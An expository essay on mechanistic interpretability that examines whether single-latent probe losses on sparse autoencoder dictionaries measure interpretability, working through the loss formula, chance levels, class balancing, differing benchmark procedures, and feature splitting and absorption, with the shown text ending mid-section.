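# Do probe losses on individual features measure interpretability?

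## Feature dictionaries, probes and the inference in question

A feature dictionary is a learned set of units into which researchers decompose the internal activity of a neural network. They hope that each unit will correspond to something a person can name, such as a dog in a photograph or praise in a film review. Several tests measure how well a dictionary does this. In one of the easiest to run, researchers take human yes/no annotations of the inputs, find the single unit that best predicts each annotation, and average the remaining prediction error. This average is called the probe loss, and lower is better. A low probe loss is evidence that the dictionary is interpretable only under assumptions that the test does not check.

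### Activations and directions

When a network processes a sentence or an image, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, passes 768 of them from layer to layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and most work on dictionaries assumes that properties of the input correspond to directions in that space: the warmer the review, the further its activations lie along some fixed line. A property that a model is supposed to represent internally is a feature. The word stands for a hypothesis about the model, since nobody can open a trained network and find its features written down. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the hypothesis as a weighted sum,

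$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present in the input.

Researchers can sometimes find a feature in an individual neuron, a single entry in the list. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found neurons in language models that fire on French text and hardly anywhere else. They also found one, in a 70-million-parameter model, that fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those 20 would have taken it for a detector of German spelling.

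One cause is that a layer may have to represent more features than it has dimensions, and then some of their directions must overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this arrangement, called superposition, in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In a two-feature example from Shi and colleagues, a single number represents both "written in French" and "mentions a dog", with French adding 1 and a dog subtracting 1. Taking the positive part as French and the negative part as the dog gives the right answer unless a French text mentions a dog, in which case the two cancel and both seem absent. If each feature occurs independently in one input in a hundred, this rule accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance of each, while the best linear rule accounts for half, however rare the features are. So superposition works well when features seldom occur together,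 and recovering the features can take a nonlinear step.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without crowding. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features, yet the directions do not overlap and no information is lost. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not by itself evidence of superposition. In either case, the unit to look for is a direction rather than a single neuron.

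### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions without any labels. Its units are called latents. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list $z$ with one entry per latent, most of them zero:

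$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row for each latent, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from whichever latents are active:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The decoder scales a few of these directions by their latents' activation values and adds them up. This is the weighted sum from before, with learned directions instead of hypothetical ones.

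Training moves the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises large values in $z$, which drives most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer the TopK variant, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. One of their dictionaries for GPT-2 small has 32,768 latents, more than forty for each dimension of the activations, and 32 of them can be active on a given token. Their largest dictionary, for GPT-4, has 16 million latents.

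Nothing in this procedure depends on what the latents mean. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading latents densely through the space, yet would have no structure worth studying. Dictionaries need a further test because good reconstruction from few latents does not guarantee that any latent stands for anything.

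### Labels in place of an answer key

Researchers who build an artificial network and choose its features themselves can compare the learned directions with the true ones. In a trained language model, the true features are unknown. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason why the field trains its dictionaries on proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction. People can still judge whether a picture contains a dog or whether a review is positive, and these annotations provide a different kind of proxy. An annotation used as the target for a latent is called a concept label.

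Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, go further and define interpretability as the degree to which latents match concepts that humans understand, with annotations as a scalable stand-in for human judgement. This definition is a stipulation, and under it a latent that matches a label needs little further argument to count as interpretable. They also test latents on pairs of images that differ in one attribute, because a latent can correlate with an attribute without encoding it.

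The usual tool for the comparison is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal values. If a linear classifier can predict sentiment from a layer of GPT-2 small, then sentiment is linearly recoverable from that layer, though perhaps only by combining all 768 of the layer's values. Gurnee and colleagues limited the classifier to at most $k$ neurons, and in the strictest case to one. They applied this sparse probing to more than 100 features in seven language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

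Gurnee and colleagues used the probe to find neurons, which they then examined by other means. For a French neuron, they compared its activations token by token in French and in other text, then held its value at zero to measure the effect on the model's prediction loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, this raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and left the loss on other text nearly unchanged. In the largest model, the rise on French text was 0.2 per cent. They warned that probing results do not support especially strong conclusions without secondary analysis of this sort.

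A year later, Gao and colleagues used the search tool to grade dictionaries. They assembled 61 yes/no tasks, fitted a one-input logistic classifier to every latent on every task, and recorded the lowest loss for each task. They reasoned that if one expects a good dictionary to contain a certain feature, such as sentiment (one of their two examples), one can check whether it is there. They valued the test because it takes little compute, but conceded that it "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural".

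Gao and colleagues listed probe loss as one of four measures, along with downstream loss (how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations), explainability (whether a simple explanation captures when a latent fires) and ablation sparsity (whether removing a latent changes only a few of the model's outputs). Improving one measure can worsen another. When Gao and colleagues let more latents fire at once, probe loss improved up to a point, but explanations based on token patterns got worse.

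Karvonen and colleagues include a version of the single-latent test among the eight metrics of their benchmark, under concept detection. They list interpretability separately and use a language model to judge it. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) applied the test to image models, using 432 labels from Open Images. They warn that differences in probe loss need not reflect alignment quality, interpretability or the general usefulness of a representation.

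### Five claims about one latent

That warning covers several distinct ways in which a latent with a good score can disappoint. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, helps to distinguish them by separating four claims that the literature tends to conflate. As an example, a language model's dictionary might contain a "sentiment latent" that fires on favourable film reviews but not on hostile ones, and a probe on it might predict the label "positive" with little error.

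Recoverability is the claim that the dictionary has found a structure specified in advance. For the sentiment latent, this would mean that its direction is the one along which the model stores sentiment. This claim is much stronger than linear recoverability, which requires only that some linear classifier can predict the label. Researchers can check recoverability directly in synthetic data, where they know the true directions, but in a natural language model the evidence is indirect.

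Semantic interpretability concerns the description people attach to the latent. "Fires on praise" is a hypothesis about when the latent should fire and when it should not. It should fire on praise in words that no earlier example contained, but not when a hostile reviewer quotes someone else's praise to mock it. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the latent. Stronger support comes from testing the description on hard negatives, which are near misses like the mocking review.

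Suppose next that the model, having read a favourable review, predicts that the reviewer will recommend the film. Mechanistic faithfulness is the claim that the model reaches this prediction by way of the variable that the sentiment latent picks out. A latent could track sentiment without error and still reflect information that later layers ignore. (Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" for accurate reconstruction, which is a different and weaker condition.)

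Behavioural utility requires only success at a stated task, such as sorting reviews or making generated text more cheerful. It does not depend on how the model itself computes. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the mechanistic explanation of it is wrong.

All four claims may be true of the same latent, but their definitions don't guarantee that. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction with a six-level scale. At the lowest level, some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. At the highest, an account predicts the network's behaviour under changes that were not used to build the account. They place a successful probe near the bottom.

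A fifth claim arises when several models share one dictionary. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues train such a dictionary on the vision model DINO and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model that handles both pictures and captions. They want cross-model alignment, which means that a latent should represent the same concept whichever model activates it. Two language models could each have an excellent sentiment latent and still fail this condition, if the two latents were at different positions in the dictionary. In one of the training set-ups that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared, latent 6463 responded to one type of image through DINO and to another through CLIP's image encoder, and never fired for CLIP's text encoder.

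### From a low loss to "interpretable"

The inference in question is that if single latents in a dictionary predict human labels with low loss, the latents are interpretable. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues state it this directly, but a reader who sees a column of scores labelled "lower is better" can easily draw it. The inference needs at least four premises, and a fifth if "interpretable" is to mean everything people usually want it to mean. Each premise can fail while others hold, so each needs its own evidence. The sections below discuss them in turn.

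1. The label names something the model represents. People divide reviews into positive and negative, and the model must have some internal counterpart to that division. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most humans would recognise, which comes close to building this premise into the word. If a feature is a hypothesis about the model, the premise is a separate claim.

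2. The concept sits in one latent. This condition is called isolation, and a search for the single best latent presupposes it. A dictionary might instead divide sentiment among several narrower latents (feature splitting), or have a general sentiment latent that stays silent on some favourable reviews because a more specific latent fires in its place (feature absorption).

3. The match is not luck. The search keeps the best of thousands of candidates, or millions. The sentiment latent must have won because of sentiment, and not because some latent in so large a pool was bound to fit the label.

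4. Predicting the label amounts to meaning it. This is the step from "the latent's value forecasts the label 'positive'" to "the latent stands for positive sentiment". How long a step it is depends on the definition of interpretability. If the word means nothing more than a match with annotations, the step is close to trivial. If it means a description that survives near misses, as it does for Lamsiyah and colleagues, the step is substantial.

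5. Meaning it implies being used or useful. Here the conclusion passes from what the latent stands for to what the model computes with it, or to what people can do with it.

None of these implies cross-model alignment. Any conclusion about alignment would also require assuming that the latent that best predicts "positive" in one model is the latent that represents positive sentiment in the other.

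## How probe loss is computed and what the number says

These premises all start from a low probe loss. The loss depends on the latents, but also on how researchers balance the labels, which value of a latent they feed to the probe, and which latents they try. Papers differ on all of these choices.

### From one latent to a loss

Suppose the sentiment latent has the value 4 on a warm review and 0 on a hostile one. A single-latent probe multiplies this value by a weight $w$, adds a bias $b$, and passes the result through the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into a probability. With $w = 2$ and $b = -4$, the probe gives the warm review a 98 per cent chance of being positive and the hostile one a 2 per cent chance.

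The cross-entropy on an input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. It is about 0.02 for both of these reviews, and would be 0.69 if the probability were 50 per cent. If the latent had stayed at 0 on a warm review, the correct label would have received a probability of only about 2 per cent, giving a cross-entropy of 4.0. A few confident mistakes can outweigh many good predictions, so when such mistakes are common, the best-fitting probe gives less extreme probabilities.

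For a single label, the measure that Gao and colleagues introduced is

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big].$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the label applies to the input and 0 otherwise, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Minimising over $w$ and $b$ fits a probe to one latent, minimising over $i$ selects the latent whose probe has the lowest loss, and averaging these lowest losses over labels gives the probe loss.

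The 2025 version of Gao and colleagues' paper includes the minus signs, but the 2024 version and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' paper omit them. Without the minus signs, the expression has no minimum, because it falls without limit as the probe grows more confident in the wrong label. Both groups report positive losses, so the error is only in the printed equation.

The formula uses the latents' values, which come from the encoder, not the decoder's directions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder of a public dictionary for Google's language model Gemma-2-2b, so that each latent's value was paired with another latent's direction. Probes on five latents were right 85.8 per cent of the time before the shuffle and 85.7 per cent after. A good probe score is therefore evidence about when a latent fires, but not about whether its decoder direction is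 the right one.

### Chance, and the uncertainty that remains

If a latent carries no information about the label, the best probe sets $w$ to zero and gives every input the same probability. When half of the inputs are positive, the best constant is 50 per cent and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. This is the chance level for balanced labels. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is positive, the best constant is $\pi$ itself, and its loss is

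$$-\pi\ln\pi-(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi).$$

A probe that always predicts the base rate has a loss of 0.500 when one input in five is positive and 0.056 when one in a hundred is. A loss of 0.5 is therefore clearly better than chance if the labels are balanced, but no better if a fifth of them are positive.

A latent that settles the label completely allows a loss of zero. Most latents fall somewhere in between. Suppose that among all inputs on which a latent has a certain value, two thirds are positive. Someone who knows only that value can do no better, on average, than to give a probability of two thirds. A bolder figure costs too much on the remaining third, and a more timid one wastes what the value reveals. Even the ideal figure has an expected cost of 0.637, because the value leaves the label open. The average of this ideal cost over all values of the latent is the conditional entropy, $H(y \mid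 z)$, which measures the uncertainty about the label that remains once the latent is known. For any probe on that latent,

$$\text{expected loss} = H(y \mid z) + \text{extra cost of probabilities that differ from the ideal ones},$$

and the extra cost is never negative. So the best attainable loss is an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. Its distance below the chance level estimates how much the latent reveals about the label, a quantity that information theorists call mutual information.

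For an on/off latent the estimate can be exact, because $w$ and $b$ are enough to give each of its two values the ideal probability. For a graded latent the estimate can be poor, because the logistic curve can only rise or only fall. If a latent has middling values on positive reviews and either very low or very high values on hostile ones, it may determine the label perfectly, yet its single-latent probe will score badly. A probe's loss will also be slightly too low when measured on the inputs used to fit it, and on new inputs it can even exceed 0.693.

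Losses are easier to understand as probabilities. The quantity $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the probe gives to the correct label. A loss of 0.693 corresponds to 50 per cent, 0.6 to 55 per cent, 0.477 to 62 per cent and 0.1 to 90 per cent.

### Two different latents with one score

Two latents that people would describe differently both have the middle value in that list. Each is either on or off. Latent A fires on half of the pictures that contain a dog and never on pictures without one. Latent B fires on every picture that contains a dog and on half of the pictures that don't.

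In a balanced sample, A fires on a quarter of the pictures, and all of these show dogs. It is off on the other three quarters, of which one third show dogs. A probability of one third has an expected cost of 0.637, so the loss is

$$\tfrac14\times 0+\tfrac34\times 0.637=0.477.$$

B, the reverse case, fires on three quarters of the pictures. Two thirds of those show dogs, and there is never a dog when B is off. Its loss is also 0.477.

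Dogs may be rare outside the balanced sample. In a collection of 10,000 pictures with 100 dogs, A fires on 50 pictures, all of dogs, while B fires on 5,050, of which 100, or about 2 per cent, are of dogs.

| | Latent A | Latent B | Uninformative latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on dog pictures | 50% | 100% | – |
| Fires on other pictures | 0% | 50% | – |
| Loss, half of the pictures positive | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.693 |
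| Loss, 1% of the pictures positive | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| Correct firings, 1% of the pictures positive | 100% | 2% | – |

Latents A and B tie for two reasons. The loss adds missed cases and false alarms together, so a latent that only misses cases can score the same as one that only raises false alarms. Balancing the sample then replaces the real ratio of 99 negatives per positive with one to one, which makes false alarms look far less frequent than they are. In the balanced sample, each latent removes 31 per cent of the uncertainty about the label. At the real ratio, A removes 44 per cent and B removes 12 per cent.

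Researchers still have good reason to balance the classes. Without balancing, a useless probe on a rare label would score 0.056, which looks excellent next to 0.693, and rare labels would hardly affect the average. But a balanced score does not measure how often a latent is right when it fires in ordinary use, which is what a person sees when browsing its activations. Someone looking through B's firings would find about one dog in every fifty pictures and would not call B a dog latent.

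Reporting recall and precision separately would distinguish the two faults. Recall is the share of positives on which a latent fires (50 per cent for A, 100 for B), and precision is the share of its firings that are correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report both in *SynthSAEBench*. They construct artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions, train dictionaries of 4,096 latents on them, and treat each latent as an on/off detector of the known feature whose direction is closest to its own. Their benchmark reproduces a trade-off between precision and recall that other researchers had seen in dictionaries for language models. The balance between the two depends on L0, the number of latents that fire at once. Changing L0 can therefore reduce one fault while increasing the other, and a single loss may not show this.

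Averaging over labels loses more detail. A dictionary with a perfect latent for half of the labels and no informative latent for the rest scores 0.347. A dictionary whose best latent for every label is mediocre, with a loss of 0.347, gets the same score, though it may contain no excellent latents.

### Three ways of running the test

Gao and colleagues, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues run the single-latent test in ways that differ at almost every step.

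| Step | Gao and colleagues | Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 61 text tasks | 432 labels for photographs | 35 text tasks |
| Share of positives | Not stated | One half | At least one fifth |
| Value of the latent | Before the sparsity step | On or off | Average over a text's tokens |
| Latents tried | All | The 20 that fire on most positives | The one whose mean differs most between classes |
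| Score | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy on held-out images | Accuracy on held-out texts |

The difficulty of the probe tasks depends on the labels. Nine of Gao and colleagues' tasks concern languages, 21 concern two-word phrases such as "blood pressure", and others come from sets of questions about science, common sense or ethics. Karvonen and colleagues use professions, product categories, sentiment, news topics, human languages and programming languages. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues start with the 601 labels of the Open Images test set and discard the 169 that have fewer than 50 positive images, so those rare concepts don't affect any dictionary's score.

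The test for each remaining label uses a sample with as many negative images as positive ones. This balancing changes the class proportions most for the rarest labels. The full test set contains 112,699 images, so for a label with 50 positives the sample includes only 50 of the 112,649 negatives. A latent that fires on all the positives and 1 per cent of the negatives would have an ideal balanced loss of 0.028, close to perfect. Over the full test set, it would fire on 50 images with the object and about 1,130 without it, so about 96 per cent of its firings would be false alarms. Gao and colleagues do not state the class balance of their tasks, so 0.693 is not necessarily the chance level for their averages.

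Gao and colleagues give the probe each latent's value from before the step that sets all but the largest latents to zero. At that stage each latent is a weighted sum of the model's activations, so their probe is an ordinary linear classifier restricted to one of the encoder's directions. A latent that ranks the inputs correctly can do well in this test even if the sparsity step would set it to zero on many positive inputs, leaving it out of the sparse code that people inspect for those inputs.

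Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues describe the input as sparse values, which would be graded, in their main text, but their appendix reduces each latent to whether it is above zero. If the appendix is right, how strongly a latent fires does not affect the loss. Suppose a latent fires strongly on dogs and faintly on half of all other pictures. A probe given graded values can place its threshold between faint and strong and reach a loss near zero. With on/off values, the same latent is latent B, with a loss of 0.477. Chanin similarly points out that because the probe learns its own threshold, the accuracy version does not penalise a latent for firing more often than it should.

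A latent has a separate value on every token of a text, so Karvonen and colleagues average its values over the text, which they cut to 128 tokens. Averaging suits latents for properties that run through a whole text, such as its language, but a latent that fires only once, on an informative phrase, has its value divided by up to 128. They also tried taking the maximum over the tokens, but kept the average because it gave slightly higher accuracy.

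The next step is to choose which latents to try. Gao and colleagues test all of them, which cannot miss a good latent but makes chance matches most likely, a problem that a later section examines. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues have 8,192 latents and keep the 20 that fire on the most positive training images. This filter does not count false alarms. A latent that fired on every image would rank first although it carries no information about the label, and B would rank above A. If 20 latents each fire on more than half of the positives, A is never tested, however precise it is. The reported loss on any one label can therefore be higher than the loss of the best latent in the dictionary.

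The selection rule in Karvonen and colleagues depends on each latent's scale. They compute each latent's mean value on positive and on negative texts and take the latent with the largest difference. A latent that is always 0 on negatives and 1 on positives separates them perfectly, with a difference of 1. Another latent might average 20 on negatives and 23 on positives but vary so much that it barely separates them, and the rule would select it because its difference is 3. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses a similar rule and notes that dividing by each latent's mean activation would make it more robust. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks latents by the mutual information between firing and label. For on/off latents, this gives the same order as the ideal probe loss, with A and B tied in a balanced sample.

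Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fit the probes on 70 per cent of the images for a label, use 15 per cent to choose among the 20 candidates, and report the loss on the final 15 per cent. Using separate images for the final score removes some of the optimistic bias from picking the best candidate. The probes also have a standard penalty on large weights, which raises the loss when there are few training images. With 50 positives, the probe has only 70 training images, too few to outweigh the penalty, so a latent that matched the label perfectly would score about 0.12 instead of zero. With 5,000 positives, it would score about 0.003. Two labels can therefore differ in loss just because one is rarer in the dataset.

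Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy, which measures the share of correct yes/no answers and ignores confidence. If a fifth of the texts are positive and a latent raises the chance of a positive to 40 per cent when it fires, the best answer is still "no" every time. Accuracy therefore stays at 80 per cent, although cross-entropy improves. Accuracy also does not separate A from B, because each gives 75 per cent in a balanced sample.

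Losses from different papers therefore have no common scale. The lowest average loss that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report for any set-up is 0.49, slightly worse than latents A and B. The same dictionary might well score lower under the procedure of Gao and colleagues, with no change to its latents, because the probe would receive graded values and could be fitted to any of the 8,192 latents. The field is not converging on one procedure either. In November 2026, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* used the benchmark's 35 tasks and mean-difference rule, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used four text datasets and its own selection rule, and set the penalty strength by cross-validation.

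### What Gao and colleagues found

Differences between probe losses can still be informative when the losses are computed by the same procedure. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that probe loss generally improved as they added latents to the dictionary. It also improved at first as they let more latents fire at once, but it was worse again with 512 active latents for activations with 768 dimensions. In that range, many latents fired on a large share of all tokens, so the dictionaries were hardly sparse. At the same sparsity, TopK dictionaries generally had lower probe losses than basic ReLU ones.

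Dictionaries trained on later layers of GPT-2 small also had better probe losses, but their latents were harder to explain by simple token patterns than those from earlier layers. Choosing a layer by probe loss alone would therefore yield latents that are harder to describe, at least by simple token patterns. The two measures also diverge when L0 rises.

For GPT-4, probe loss fell throughout training for dictionaries of 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents. In the largest dictionary, latents for the probe tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens. The same test on the raw channels, the individual numbers in the model's activations, gave a baseline loss of 0.600. The dictionaries did better than the raw channels, as they also did on GPT-2 small.

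These results are the best argument for probe loss as a measure of interpretability. Training a dictionary to rebuild activations from a few latents makes individual latents better predictors of human labels, even though the training objective doesn't use those labels. But the comparison with raw channels favors the dictionary, because a dictionary of 16 million latents offers far more candidates than the activations have channels. The trend with dictionary width has the same problem, since wider dictionaries offer more candidates. The improvement during training is harder to explain this way, because the total number of latents stays fixed.

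Gao and colleagues called the metric "quite noisy" and suggested that more and better tasks would help. Karvonen and colleagues quoted the remark when their own probing scores fell within a narrow range and barely differed between types of dictionary. All of those scores still beat a raw-channel accuracy of 65 per cent.

Chanin has since measured the noise in the accuracy version by running the single-latent test five times on one dictionary with 65,000 latents, varying only the random seed. The mean accuracy was 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009. If researchers test two dictionaries once each, their scores must differ by about 0.035 for the gap to be reliable at the 95 per cent level. A later variant with 113 tasks and a cross-validated penalty lowered that threshold to 0.004, which supports the suggestion that using more tasks would help. These figures are for accuracy, so they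 do not apply directly to cross-entropy losses.

The other caution concerned assumptions about which features are natural, which affect the score through the choice of tasks. The 30 tasks on languages and two-word phrases, for example, make up almost half of the average. A clean latent for "blood pressure" improves a dictionary's score, but an equally clean latent for a pattern nobody labeled does not. If a model sorted reviews mainly by the kind of product and had no single internal variable for praise, a dictionary that captured this arrangement correctly could still score worse on sentiment, and more data would make that score less noisy but wouldn't remove the bias.

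## Do labelled concepts correspond to single latents?

The first two premises are that the model represents the labelled property and that the dictionary has a single latent for it. Neither is guaranteed, because annotators choose labels without examining the model and researchers train SAEs without using the labels.

### Labels and what the model represents

For some labels, there is good evidence that the model has the relevant information. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma-2-2B using one label for each letter of the alphabet, such as "starts with S". They chose words that are single tokens, so the input does not spell them out. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the model still usually names the first letter correctly, and a linear probe on its activations can also recover the letter.

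A model can represent a labelled concept well while another model does not. Karvonen and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B with the much smaller Pythia-160M. Reconstruction followed similar trends in both, but the metrics that rely on labelled concepts, including sparse probing, showed substantially different patterns. Their explanation is that the smaller model probably represents spelling, professions and demographic attributes only weakly. If they are right, a poor probe score on Pythia-160M is partly due to the model, and a better dictionary would not fix that part. A linear probe on all of the activations is a partial check. If that probe can't predict the label either, there is little reason to blame the dictionary.

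Labels can also be incomplete. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues warn that annotators of Open Images have not marked every object in every picture. Suppose an object appears in 40 per cent of pictures and annotators marked it in half of those. A perfect latent for the object fires on all the positives but also on a quarter of the supposed negatives, so its balanced loss is 0.313 instead of zero. The effect is small for rare objects, because few unmarked cases end up among the negatives.

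Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, starting from a latent and looking for its label. For each latent, they took the images on which it fired most strongly and measured how many shared the most common label. With CLIP's image encoder and their full method, the average was 80 per cent for the top 10 images and 64 per cent for the top 100. So a latent's strongest firings often match a label, and its weaker ones match less well. The researchers use these figures only to compare methods, because a latent could follow a coherent concept that the dataset doesn't label.

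A latent that is more specific than its label can have a poor probe loss, while one that is more general can have a very good one. Suppose that the label is "dog" and a latent fires on every poodle and on nothing else. If a tenth of the dogs are poodles, the latent's balanced loss is 0.657, close to the chance level of 0.693. Now suppose that the label is "poodle" and a latent fires on every dog and on nothing else. If 5 per cent of the pictures without poodles show other dogs, its balanced loss is only 0.101. The loss is low because most of the negatives contain no dogs, so few of them test whether the latent distinguishes poodles from other dogs.

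Some labels are combinations of features. "Starts with L" covers words with a capital L and words with a lowercase l, and one of the dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues examined has a separate latent for each. The model might have one internal variable for the letter or two variables for its two forms. A linear probe on the full activations can't show which, because it can combine two directions to predict the label. Its success is therefore evidence that the information is present, but not that the label corresponds to a single feature.

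The last problem with labels lowers the loss instead of raising it. A label may correlate with a surface cue that the model represents, and a latent for that cue will then predict the label. One task in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark is to identify a file's programming language. They drop the first 150 characters of each file, in what they call a crude attempt to avoid licence headers. Otherwise, a latent for the wording of a licence could predict "Java" if that licence were more common in Java files than in other files. Similarly, if most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, a latent for female pronouns will partly predict "nurse", even in a model with no variable for nursing.

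### The same assumption in older research

Researchers were pairing units with labels well before sparse autoencoders. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues matched individual units of image networks with labelled concepts such as textures and parts of objects. According to Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, such work found neurons that align with human concepts, but later studies found that many neurons are polysemantic. With dictionaries, researchers label latents instead of neurons, but single-latent probes still pair each concept with one latent.

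Research on disentangled representations started from the factors that produce the data. For example, a program might draw pictures by choosing an object's colour, size and position independently. A representation is disentangled if each of these factors has its own coordinate. Researchers hoped that an algorithm could find such coordinates from unlabelled pictures.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without inductive biases, which are assumptions built into the learning method and the choice of data. A two-factor case shows why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

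$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Then $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal. One program could draw its pictures from $z_1$ and $z_2$. Another could choose $u_1$ and $u_2$, convert them into $z_1$ and $z_2$, and draw from those. Both programs produce the same pictures equally often. Coordinates that follow $z_1$ and $z_2$ are disentangled for the first program but entangled for the second, because a change in $u_1$ alone changes both coordinates. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, explains the theorem by saying that the two generating processes are equally plausible and that no number of samples can show which one a representation should disentangle.

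Their experiments supported the same conclusion. The methods they tested enforced the properties that their training objectives encouraged, but identifying the well-disentangled models seemed to require supervision. Greater disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. The longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that what counts as disentangled can depend on the metric.

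The theorem does not rule out success for sparse autoencoders, because sparsity is an inductive bias. Suppose that features are usually absent, and that on some input only $z_1$ is active, with the value 1. Along the rotated axes, the same input has two active values, $u_1=u_2=0.71$, with a total of 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the original axes. But the axes with the sparsest code need not be the ones that annotators labelled.

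### One concept split among several latents

Feature splitting is one way the sparsest code can differ from the labels. A narrow dictionary might have a single latent for mathematics where a wider one has latents for algebra, geometry and other branches. The two latents for the letter L are a small example, from a dictionary with 16,000 latents for the first layer that Chanin and colleagues examined. Latent 7112 fires on words with a lowercase l and latent 7657 on words with a capital L.

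Chanin and colleagues detected this split by k-sparse probing. They scored each probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. They counted a split when an additional latent raised the score by more than 0.03. For L, a second latent raised it by about 0.08, and each one after that by less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent raised it by as much as 0.01.

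The cost of a split in probe loss is easy to calculate for latents that, like latent A, never fire on negatives. If such a latent fires on a share $r$ of the positives in a balanced sample, then a share $(1-r)/(2-r)$ of the inputs on which it is off are positive, and the calculation for latent A becomes

$$\left(1-\frac r2\right)h\!\left(\frac{1-r}{2-r}\right),\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

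| What the dictionary does with the concept | Positives on which the best latent fires | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One latent covers every case | 100% | 0 |
| One latent misses a twentieth of cases | 95% | 0.101 |
| One latent misses a fifth of cases | 80% | 0.270 |
| Two latents divide it evenly | 50% | 0.477 |
| Four latents divide it evenly | 25% | 0.598 |
| Ten latents divide it evenly | 10% | 0.657 |
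| No latent is informative | – | 0.693 |

If ten latents divide a concept evenly, with exactly one firing when the concept is present and none firing when it is absent, the best single-latent probe assigns the correct answer a typical probability of 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Together, the ten latents identify the concept without error.

So a high loss does not show that a dictionary is uninterpretable. If the ten latents fire on ten breeds of dog, a person can describe each of them in a word or two, and the label "dog" will still score close to chance. Discussing the letter L, Chanin and colleagues similarly point out that split latents are easy to identify, and that separate latents for capital and lowercase letters may be more useful for some purposes than one for both. But ten latents that divided the dogs in a way nobody could describe would also score 0.657.

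### Absorption, and gaps that the description hides

Absorption also makes a latent miss some positives, but you can't tell which ones from the latent's description. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. If all of latent 6510's errors were missed positives, its F1 score would imply a recall of 68 per cent and a balanced loss of about 0.37.

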